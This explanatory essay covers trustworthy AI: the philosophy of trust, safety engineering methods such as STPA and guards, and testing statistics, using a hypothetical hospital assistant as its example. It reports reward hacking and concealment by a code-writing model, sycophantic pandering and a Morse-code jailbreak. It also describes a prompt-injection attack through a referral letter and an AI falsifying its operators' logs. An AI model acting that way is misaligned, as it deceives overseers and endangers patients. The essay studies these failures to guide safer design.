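# Making AI systems trustworthy through safety engineering, secure design and regulation

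## What does it mean for an AI system to be trustworthy?

Trustworthy AI is a goal in engineering, law and public policy. The aim is to build AI systems, and run the companies that make them, so that everyone else has good reason to rely on the results. The phrase spread through policy circles after June 2018, when the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. It now covers very different kinds of work. Some researchers want to engineer AI the way others engineer aircraft and nuclear reactors. Others want to test it, make written arguments that it is safe, prove mathematically that it cannot do certain things, or harden it against attackers. Lawmakers want to regulate the companies, and auditors want to inspect them from the inside.

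AI systems range from narrow ones, such as the software that steers a driverless car, to general-purpose models, such as large language models, which people can put to many uses their developer did not specify. General-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier models.

Suppose a hospital gives its patients an AI assistant for medical advice. A patient types in symptoms, and the assistant suggests resting, seeing a pharmacist or coming in that day. It can also read referral letters, book appointments and send prescription requests to a doctor. It runs on a general-purpose model that the hospital licenses from a developer. What would the hospital or the patient need to know before relying on it?

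### Trust and the grounds for it

Trust is an attitude, and a patient can trust a hospital's AI assistant for bad reasons, such as its polite writing or the hospital's logo. Trustworthiness is what would justify that trust. Reliance is a behavior, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes as what a person does after handing over a task. People can rely on a system they barely trust, as when a night nurse who doubts the assistant uses it because there is nobody else to ask. Research on trust in AI usually aims to match people's trust to what the system can do. Too much trust could lead a patient to stay home with appendicitis on the assistant's advice, and too little could leave the hospital paying for a tool that nobody uses.

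Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits the real qualities of the thing trusted, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. This distinction matters for every method of checking AI. As *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out, neither kind of trust guarantees the other. If a doctor trusts an excellent AI assistant on a hunch, the trust is well-grounded but not justified. Trust in a poor assistant can still be justified if the doctor relied on a careful, honest test report that was mistaken.

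*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* asks what evidence would justify a physician's belief in a system that predicts sepsis in intensive care. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust naive when a good track record is its only support, because such trust assumes only that the future will be like the past. The hospital assistant may do well all winter and then encounter a new drug, or the developer may replace its underlying model.

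### Can anyone trust software?

Several philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Joshua Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, compares two people. Stan, a thief, has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and is planning a burglary around her routine. Brendan, who is chronically ill, sees the GP who has treated him for 15 years about a worsening pain. Both men rely on someone, but it sounds odd to say that Stan trusts the homeowner.

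On some accounts, Brendan has a belief about the doctor's motives that Stan lacks. Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another person's goodwill, and Russell Hardin as the belief that the other person takes my interests into account because they are mine. On other accounts, the belief is about what the doctor ought to do. If I trust a doctor with my treatment, the doctor owes me a genuine attempt, and I may blame them if they don't make one. Hatherley argues that software can't be trusted in either sense, because it has no motives and because blaming it seems misguided when a wrong diagnosis kills a patient. People look instead to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley prefers the term "reliable AI".

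Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, came to much the same verdict. AI has neither the emotions that one account of trust requires nor the responsibility that another requires. It does satisfy a "rational" account, but Ryan thinks that account does not describe trust at all. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, was blunter. His 2019 op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, dismisses the idea as "conceptual nonsense" on the ground that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. (In the same piece he called the group's guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, and also the best in the world on the subject.)

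Defenders of the phrase "trustworthy AI" start from ordinary speech, in which people say they trust their car because it is almost new and well maintained, or distrust the neighbour's because it has not passed a safety test in years. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to commentators, argues that anyone who thinks these people are confused must explain how the confusion became so widespread. The philosophers Simion and Kelp also have an account of what makes a machine trustworthy, which *Beyond the algorithm* summarises. An artefact gets obligations from the function its designer intended and from the function it has acquired through a history of success. It is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet those obligations, and it does not need goodwill. The account also suggests why "reliable" is too weak a word, since no patient should want an assistant that reliably steers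 everyone towards the hospital's most expensive clinic.

In *Data over dialogue* (2025), Hatherley replies to other critics. He argues that none of them successfully distinguishes trust from mere reliance, or shows that trust in a medical AI system is more than trust in its developers.

Hatherley is probably right about present software if trust means what Brendan has, but probably wrong if it means what car owners have. Not much engineering depends on which sense is used, but his point about blame matters more in practice. A hospital cannot escape its own responsibility by saying that the assistant was at fault. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, about a decision-support tool for childbirth, takes the middle position that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to the people and processes behind it. In *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate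 framework*, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had asked the EU's experts, while they were drafting, whether the AI was supposed to be trustworthy, or the people behind it, or a combination.

It is sensible to define trustworthiness as the properties of both an AI system and its makers that justify relying on the system. Car owners already judge their cars this way, partly by the state of the brakes and partly by the brand, the garage and the inspection.

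### Safety, security and the right requirements

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm that the system does to people and their surroundings. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Suppose the assistant recommends painkillers without information about the patient's other medicines. Most patients will be fine, but ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in a patient on blood thinners. The hazard is the missing information, and it exists even when no patient is harmed.

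Security is the protection of the system against people who try to misuse, steal or subvert it. The hospital assistant needs strong security because it is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, code or a web browser. Somebody could slip a sentence into a referral letter telling the assistant to send the patient's record to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works if the assistant follows the sentence as an instruction instead of reading it only as data. Security failures often become safety failures. For example, an attacker who can redirect the assistant's prescription requests can hurt a patient.

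Engineers also distinguish validation from verification. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda for AI safety, frames validation as the question "did I build the right system?" and verification as "did I build the system right?" Suppose the hospital requires the assistant to agree with its clinical guidelines in 99 of every 100 test cases. Verification means checking that the assistant meets this requirement, and validation means checking that the requirement was the right one. If the guidelines cover only adults and parents start typing in their children's symptoms, the assistant can pass every test and still be dangerous.

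Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties that confidence to a defined scope and to the system's whole lifecycle. Evidence about how a hospital's system performs on adult outpatients in March, for example, does not necessarily apply to children in November. A model turns inputs into outputs, and a system combines one or more models with other parts, such as an interface or a content filter. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly without ever seeing the hospital's system, so those tests may not show how that system behaves.

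### Why a trained model differs from written code

Hospitals have relied on conventional software for decades. In an ordinary dose calculator, a programmer writes a rule, such as halving the dose if the patient's kidney function is below a certain level. A pharmacist can say what the rule should be, and a reviewer can check the code against it. If the calculator gives a wrong dose, someone can usually trace the error to a line of code or a bad instruction.

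The developer of a language model writes a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers step by step until the model's outputs fit a vast body of text. Further training pushes the outputs towards answers that score well with human raters or automatic graders. The model's advice about kidney patients comes from these numbers, not from a line of code that someone wrote for that case. The advice can therefore be wrong even if the code that runs the model is flawless, a point that *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes about learning systems in general.

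Developers give an AI system a score to improve, but the score only approximates what people want. The *Singapore Consensus* describes several cases where systems improved the score without doing what people wanted. A chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of learned to pander to each user's opinions. Similarly, an assistant that learned from patient satisfaction might reassure people who need emergency care. In another case, a system that wrote computer programs found weaknesses in its scoring, wrote "let's hack", and produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. After the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it kept making them and hid them better.

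Testers can also miss failures that none of them thought to look for. One recent system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and this was discovered only after its release. Verification checks a system against its specification, but a general-purpose model has no complete specification, and a checking program cannot compare an output with a requirement like "give safe advice".

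### How the main recommendations arose

The EU's expert group began with the properties it wanted. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, for the group, is lawful, ethical and robust, and it has to meet seven requirements:

- oversight by people, who stay free to make their own informed decisions
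- safety, and robustness against errors and attacks
- respect for privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency about the system and the decisions it makes
- fairness to different groups, including access for people with disabilities
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability for what the system does

Some of these are easy to apply in the hospital. Oversight might mean that a clinician can overrule the assistant, and robustness that the hospital has a fallback plan in case it fails. Transparency means telling patients that they are dealing with a machine and what its limits are. Accountability includes redress for anyone it harms. Well-being is much harder to define, since the group extended it to future generations and other living beings.

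To make the requirements usable, the group wrote an assessment list, tried it out with volunteers in the second half of 2019 and issued a final version in July 2020. It is a checklist for *self*-assessment. The developer or the hospital fills it in, and patients have to take the answers on trust. (Binding rules came later, with the EU AI Act.)

During the consultation, Avin and Belfield, two researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was reliable, resilient to attack and safe for its users. They sent the group a list of methods missing from the draft, including red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws, and security features in AI chips. Both methods also appear in a much larger report that the pair helped to write.

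*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. It argued that ethics principles are not binding and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following its own. The report observed that air passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around flying, rather than its publicity about safety, and that recent crashes had shown that even these need constant vigilance. It therefore called on AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to support or refute. "Nobody at the developer can read what patients type" is such a claim, but "We care about your privacy" is too vague. The report made ten recommendations for producing and checking the evidence.

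| Kind | What they recommended | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | A task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits | An alternative to developers assessing themselves |
| Institutional | Red-team exercises, with shared methods | Finding risks that developers fail to anticipate |
| Institutional | Bounties for reports of bias and safety flaws | A stronger incentive to look for flaws |
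| Institutional | More sharing of information about AI incidents | Wider knowledge of how systems misbehave |
| Software | Audit-trail standards for safety-critical uses | A record that lets investigators trace an accident |
| Software | Research on interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs | Better risk assessment and auditing |
| Software | Shared tools for privacy-preserving machine learning | Firmer privacy commitments |
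| Hardware | Security features for AI chips | Stronger evidence for privacy and security claims |
| Hardware | A very detailed estimate of the computing power behind one project | Comparable claims about computing use |
| Hardware | Public money for academics' computing power | Outsiders who can check industry's claims |

Brundage and colleagues did not think verifying developers' claims would be enough. Some important claims cannot be verified. A developer could also back up everything it says and still hold poor values, ignore the communities it affects or offer no recourse to people it harms. They wanted governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

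The *Singapore Consensus* sets out priorities for technical research, mostly on general-purpose AI. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. It divides the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. For development, it follows the order of classic safety engineering, in which developers specify the behaviour they want, validate that it is the right behaviour, design a system to produce it, and verify that the system does.

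Brundage and colleagues had asked developers for evidence. The Singapore participants wanted research into how to produce it, because much of the method for doing so with general-purpose models does not yet exist. They wrote that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They also called technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" for AI safety, and left policy research to others.

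### The approaches and their questions

Seven approaches try to give people better grounds for relying on AI, and each would put a different question to the hospital.

Safety engineers would ask how the assistant could hurt somebody and whether a better design could prevent it. Testers would ask how many trials, and of what kind, would show that the assistant is safe enough. Others would ask whether the developer can write a safety case that withstands a determined critic. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Specialists in formal proof seek a stronger guarantee. They would ask whether mathematics can rule out some failure altogether, and whether the proof would still hold on a real ward. Security specialists assume that somebody is trying to subvert the assistant and ask what it could do to patients if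 the attempt succeeded.

The other two approaches deal with the organisations. Legislators have to decide what to require of developers and hospitals, and whether those rules change anyone's conduct is a separate question. Auditors ask who besides the developer can check its claims, how much that person needs to see, and who pays.

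## How do engineers make dangerous systems safe, and where does the method fail for AI?

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and chemical plants share a method for preventing deaths. They work out how a system could cause harm before they build it, write down what must never happen, and gather evidence that the design prevents it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out this method in eight steps to find out how much of it applies to today's AI models.

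### The eight steps

Take an autopilot that can hold an aircraft at a chosen altitude. Slightly simplified, its engineers would do the following:

1. Describe the environment. This covers how the aircraft flies, the weather, how each sensor can fail and how often, and the other systems and people involved. An autopilot's users, for example, are trained pilots.
2. Write the system requirements, which state what effect the autopilot must have but not how it will achieve it. In altitude-hold mode, it must keep the aircraft within a certain distance of the chosen altitude.
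3. Analyse the hazards. The engineers look for circumstances in which an autopilot with those requirements, in that environment, could lead to harm. One is that the nose pitches down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Write the safety requirements. These limit what the autopilot may do and how often it may fail, and they call for backup protection. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may lead to a catastrophe.
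5. Validate the requirements, which means checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Write the specification, which describes how the autopilot will work.
7. Build the autopilot, and verify that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Write an assurance case, the general form of a safety case, which argues that all this work justifies putting the aircraft into service.

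Engineers usually go through the steps more than once. If they add a fire-suppression system to protect the electronics, they have to ask what happens when that system fails. Someone writing the specification may also notice a danger that the hazard analysis missed. After each discovery, the engineers return to the earlier steps, until they find no new hazards.

### Where aircraft software goes wrong

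According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed. Verification relies mostly on code review, testing and static analysis (tools that examine code without running it), with very little mathematical proof. These elementary methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them. The accidents come instead from failures in requirements validation, where the software does what the engineers specified but the specification is wrong, often because of an earlier mistake such as failing to identify a hazard.

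Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Its MCAS software could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a false high reading could make MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Boeing's process had not dealt with the likelihood of that single fault or the hazards it created. Testing MCAS more thoroughly against its specification would not have helped, because the specification required MCAS to act on the reading. The rule against single faults did not prevent the crashes either, because it only works if engineers identify the fault in their hazard analysis and recognise how bad the result could be.

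In some accidents, no component fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe how the Mars Polar Lander was lost. Its software shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also made the sensors give a false signal, which was normal for such sensors, but the software requirements left this out. The engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. In another case, an airliner's software kept the pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, until there was evidence that it was on the ground, including how fast the wheels were spinning. On a very wet runway the wheels skimmed over the water, the reversers stayed locked, and the aircraft ran off the end.

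Bloomfield and Rushby do not list the accidents behind their claim, which can only be about software, since birds and ice still bring aircraft down. The claim also concerns an industry that had already verified its software. When code reliably matches its specification, the errors that remain are wrong requirements, and AI developers are nowhere near achieving that match.

### Which steps fail for AI

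Learned models are hard to specify and verify because engineers cannot trace their behaviour to lines of code. Testers have to treat them as black boxes, feeding them random inputs, checking whether small changes disrupt their behaviour, and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence.

General-purpose models also make the first five steps difficult, because nobody knows the environment in which they will be used. The developer of the hospital's model cannot tell whether customers will use it to advise patients, draft contracts or tutor children. Engineers cannot list the hazards without knowing the environment, so they have no safety requirements to validate.

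A driverless car has only one of these problems. Its engineers know it will drive on roads among pedestrians and other cars, so they can work through the first five steps, though with difficulty. They get stuck when verifying the neural network that recognises pedestrians. The hospital's assistant has both problems, because its model is learned and its developer did not build it for hospitals.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that whoever builds the application has to do the first five steps, and that developers should find out which claims about their models would help most. Aviation divides the work similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because software is safe or dangerous only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to work through some representative applications in detail,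 as well as worst cases, because a minor harm can become intolerable when a product repeats it on a vast scale.

It is often unclear who would do this work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that one company may both develop a model and sell services built on it, while other companies adapt the model for their own purposes. There is no standard way to list who depends on whom. A hospital might buy its assistant from a vendor that added its own filter to another company's model, and each company could reasonably think that the other had checked how the parts fit together. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that developers usually decide how much risk is acceptable using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds measure what a model can do but not how likely it is to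 hurt someone in a particular setting.

Frontier developers' published safety frameworks are weak on hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that they mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method for identifying hazards. The companies may do more than they publish. If they don't, it is hard to see how they could be confident that they haven't missed an important hazard.

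### Getting a safe whole from an unreliable part

When engineers can't get strong evidence about a component, they can design the rest of the system so that less depends on it. One way is to add a guard, a simple, well-understood component that blocks the other component's unsafe actions. Guards are useful where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts a request for ibuprofen. Working out what the patient needs is difficult, but checking the record for blood thinners takes a few lines of ordinary code, and engineers can take that code through all eight steps.

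A guard can protect a system without modeling how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear reactor, whose protection systems rely on a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure, coolant flow and nuclear activity. Engineers define the range of readings in which the reactor is safe, and the protection system acts if the readings approach the limits of that range. Makers of driverless cars similarly define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as certain streets in dry weather. The hospital could limit its assistant to adult outpatients with complaints on a list of common ones, and send everyone else to a nurse.

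These limits only work if something can measure whether the system is inside them. Software can easily check a patient's age or a dose. It cannot so easily check whether "rest at home" is good advice for this particular stomach ache, because the checker would need much of the medical judgement that the hospital wanted from the model in the first place. The assistant's prescription requests are therefore much easier to guard than its advice. (Guards for agents, and attackers' attempts to get round them, belong to the design of secure systems.)

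Engineers also put several protections in a row, which is called defence in depth. The hospital might restrict which drugs the assistant can request, check each request with a guard, require a doctor's approval, and have a pharmacist review the result. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. If a guard and a doctor each miss one dangerous request in 100, and their misses are unrelated, about one in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same requests, perhaps because both rely on the same incomplete record, one in 100 still gets past both.

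The same problem arises when engineers build a second version of a component and compare the two outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby say this almost certainly makes a system more reliable, but that it is very hard to show by how much. An example would be using a second language model to check the first. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so there is good reason to expect the two models to make some of the same mistakes.

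Layers can also stop working without anyone noticing. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice that the spare is flat until it is needed. Guards can fail in the same hidden way. A doctor who approves every request without reading it looks just like a careful doctor until a bad request arrives, so the hospital would have to submit some bad requests on purpose to tell the two apart. The essay also raises a worry specific to AI, that developers who train a model against a test for deception may only teach it to hide the deception, as the program-writing system hid its plans to cheat. The training would then have turned an evident failure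 into a hidden one.

Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2024 that none of the AI safety frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or defence in depth. The usual remedy for a badly behaved model was to adjust the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. A year later, Mylius listed many layers of protection around frontier models, including input filters, output monitoring and identity checks on users, but he was concerned that nobody had analysed how those layers affect one another.

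### Safety as a property of the whole system

That concern comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. She writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), that safety is "a system property, not a component property". In older methods of hazard analysis, engineers divide a system into parts, work out how each could fail, and combine the results. These methods worked well for machines made of valves and relays, but they miss accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked but the combination destroyed the spacecraft.

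For the same reason, Leveson (2026) argues in *Safety-III* that reliability and safety are different, and gives the example of a gun that fires every time somebody pulls the trigger. The gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, a hospital laboratory can analyse every blood sample correctly while patients come to harm because the results don't reach the doctor.

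Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. A controller is anything that directs a process, such as a thermostat, a pilot, a hospital manager or a regulator. It acts on the process, uses feedback to build a picture of the process, and chooses its next action based on that picture. Thomas (2024) uses this loop in *STPA Introduction* to explain how a spacecraft's computer could turn off a thruster in flight because its picture showed the craft on the ground.

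Her hazard-analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map the controllers and the actions and feedback that connect them. Next they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Finally they work out why a controller might take such an action, or why a safe action might have no effect. In terms of Bloomfield and Rushby's process, STPA analyses hazards and also produces many of the safety requirements.

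Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at lower cost. But they are the method's leading advocates, and finding more causes does not necessarily prevent more accidents. Some outside evidence comes from Google, which tried STPA on the reliability of its services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made with hindsight and concerned outages rather than injuries.

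### An STPA analysis of the hospital assistant

The hospital might begin with two losses: a patient dies or comes to harm, or private information leaks. Three hazards could lead to them:

- A patient with urgent symptoms is waiting, and no clinician knows.
- A patient receives a medicine that could harm them.
- Somebody with no right to a patient's record can read it.

Leveson and Thomas require each hazard to describe a state of the whole system that its designers can do something about, without mentioning a component or using the word "unsafe". Under these rules, "the model makes up a fact" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. An analyst who started with the model's error might miss other ways a patient could be left waiting, such as a full inbox on the ward. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "a clinician must know about every waiting patient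 with urgent symptoms". A second constraint requires the hospital to find out and act if the first fails and such a patient is waiting unnoticed.

The assistant is one of several controllers. Doctors approve or reject its prescription requests. A hospital safety team sets its permissions and can suspend it, and the developer can update the underlying model. The analysts check each control action for four kinds of problem, as in these examples.

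| Control action | Missing when needed | Harmful when taken | Too early or too late | Ends too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant tells a patient to come in today | A patient with signs of appendicitis gets no such advice | The patient needs an ambulance instead | The advice appears after the patient has logged off | Does not apply |
| Doctor approves a prescription request | A patient runs out of insulin | A patient on blood thinners gets ibuprofen | The doctor approves before the blood test comes back | A repeat prescription continues after the patient starts blood thinners |
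| Safety team suspends the assistant | The assistant keeps running after an attacker has redirected it | Nobody is free to answer the phones that night | The team acts days after an update made the advice worse | The team restarts it before anyone has fixed the fault |

Each entry leads to another constraint. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) writes these constraints in a fixed form, which says that a specific controller shall or shall not give a specific command in a specific situation. For example, the doctor shall not approve ibuprofen when the patient is taking blood thinners.

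The analysts then ask why a competent doctor would approve such a request. Suppose another hospital prescribed the blood thinner and recorded it in a scanned letter. The assistant summarises the patient's record for the doctor but can't read the scan. The doctor sees a short, clear summary that omits the blood thinner and approves the request. The doctor acted sensibly on the information they had, and the assistant summarised everything it could read. Testing either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

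Leveson ranks the possible fixes. The best is to eliminate the hazard, the next best is to make it rarer, and the last resort is to limit the damage. Her example is hospital tubing. If medication and oxygen tubes have connectors that don't fit each other, nobody can join them by mistake, whereas telling nurses to be careful only makes mistakes rarer. For the assistant, the hospital could eliminate the hazard by removing ibuprofen from the drugs it may request, make the hazard rarer by having the summary list every document the assistant failed to read, or limit the damage by having a pharmacist telephone patients the next day. The first fix is the safest but makes the assistant less useful. Leveson acknowledges a trade-off for tubing too, since universal connectors are cheaper.

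None of this required anyone to understand the inside of the model, which is the main reason STPA suits AI better than most traditional methods do. But STPA is harder to apply to a language model than to a valve. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, names three difficulties: the system is opaque, its capabilities are uncertain, and its outputs are complex. A valve can only open or close, but the assistant can tell a patient to come in today in many ways, some so gentle that the patient stays at home. STPA also does not estimate how often anything will happen, so it cannot show that the assistant is safe enough.

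STPA also takes a lot of work, because the number of table entries grows quickly with the number of controllers. Some researchers now have language models do much of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes one such tool and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included an unlogged model call, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the whole analysis. A hospital that used such a tool would also need to analyse the tool itself.

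### The dispute over ordinary engineering practice

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who himself worries about human extinction from AI, thinks that others who share this worry have been far too quick to dismiss this tradition. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that their rejection of other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very clever people had ever made. The next year he called for a written specification of how advanced AI should behave, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable errors for each area of use.

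In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, safety researcher Steven Byrnes contrasts conventional engineering with building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do what the most capable people do. Byrnes used to work at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do. For example, a sensor had to measure a certain quantity at a set interval, with noise below a set limit, in stated conditions. Byrnes compares this with an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because none existed. People would want this AI because it could work out things they couldn't, so they couldn't specify in advance what it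 should do.

Byrnes regards engineers' traditional practices as the bare minimum for the first AIs able to entrench their own power. His colleagues' instrument had to work on its first trip to the sun, and he expects that these AIs won't allow a second attempt either. He admits that he doesn't know how to apply the practices, and blames the companies that are racing to build AGI anyway.

Some readers objected to Byrnes's starting point. One suggested making models very reliable at much narrower tasks, as car makers make cars safer without solving every traffic problem. Another noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering requests for medical advice or help with bioweapons. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He accepted that language models can be that reliable at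 familiar tasks, but said nobody has made one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

A third reader, citing Leveson, proposed specifying only the outcomes to prevent. If lightning must never strike a machine, its engineers can forbid the state "outdoors in a thunderstorm" and leave its other behaviour open. Byrnes's essay had already answered a similar idea, that an AI might be required to obey the law. He argued that a clever AI will find loopholes in a list of prohibitions if it follows only the letter. If it follows the spirit, the list could be as short as "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to make an AI do that dependably.

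This is a good argument about prohibitions that the AI itself has to obey, but many of the hospital's constraints don't depend on its obedience. If the prescription system rejects every request without a doctor's approval, the assistant can't issue a drug, however it interprets its instructions. The constraint holds because the hospital can name the dangerous action, every such action goes through one channel, and the assistant can't alter the channel. An AI that ran a company would act through thousands of channels, and many of its actions would be attempts to persuade people. A 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, points out that a capable AI could also act on its own controllers, for instance by falsifying the logs its operators read or influencing the officials who regulate it.

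Achiam is therefore probably right about systems like the hospital's assistant, and Byrnes about the kind of AI he has in mind. Many real systems will fall between the two, and where a system falls can change. For example, each new tool the hospital gives its assistant opens another channel that somebody has to analyse.

### How far the comparison with nuclear power goes

People who compare AI to nuclear technology may mean weapons or power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many deal with arms races, treaties and international agencies. A smaller and more recent group looks at how countries regulate nuclear power and other hazardous industries. These works propose that developers show certain risks are below a set limit before they go ahead, as nuclear operators must, and that expert regulators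 watch a system throughout its life.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ greatly, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would not work for AI. That seems right, but her review can't show how often the comparison misleads people, since she included only works written to draw lessons from it.

One of the more useful ideas from nuclear power is the design basis, the set of worst events that a reactor must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Designers agree on this set because nobody can list everything that might happen to a reactor. The hospital could do the same by deciding, for example, how skilled an attacker its assistant must resist. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the approach but warn that AI applications can go wrong in so many ways that a list of worst events may leave large gaps.

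The comparison is weakest in how well people understand the system they are trying to control. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a nuclear power station cannot explode like an atomic bomb, as some people fear, because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That is a much stronger argument than saying an explosion is unlikely. The hospital can sometimes argue in the same way, since an assistant with no access to the prescription system can't send a prescription. But nobody can inspect a large language model and show that it is incapable of, say, manipulating a frightened patient.

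During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to MIRI's essay, one of them, Arthur Compton, decided to leave the project if the probability was higher than three in a million. As Byrnes notes in a similar example, tests of smaller bombs could not have settled the question, because a bomb with a tenth of the power might be harmless even if the full-sized one was not. The physicists could calculate the answer before the first test because they understood the physical laws involved. AI developers have no such theory of what a more capable model will do, so they have to rely much more on tests.

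## How much safety can testing demonstrate?

Tests can show that a system is dangerous much faster than they can show that it is safe. One bad answer proves that the hospital's assistant can give bad answers. After a thousand good answers, testers still don't know how often it gives bad ones, but they can calculate how much doubt remains with simple arithmetic.

### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital asks its assistant 300 test questions and doctors find no dangerous answer. The hospital may just have been lucky. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance that one answer is safe is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ.

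If one answer in ten were dangerous, 300 safe answers in a row would be almost impossible, so the hospital can rule that rate out. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the assistant would have a 74% chance of a perfect score, so the hospital can't rule that out. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and reject any rate that would make a perfect score less likely than that. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of

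(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. For the hospital's 300 questions, the bound is about one in 100. If the assistant answers 500 patients a day, its perfect score is compatible with five dangerous answers a day.

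The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the assistant would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. It does not mean that the assistant has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the hospital knew before the test.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need roughly 475 questions in total, with only one failure, to bring the bound back to one in 100. If the developer fixes the fault, the count should, strictly speaking, restart from zero, because the earlier answers came from a different system.

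### Aircraft, roads and a billion prompts

Aviation has one of the strictest safety targets. A critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) present this limit as a model for AI regulation. Showing by testing alone that a function meets the limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. Engineers therefore infer the failure rate largely from the design, for example by showing that a catastrophe would need several independent faults at once, each common enough to measure.

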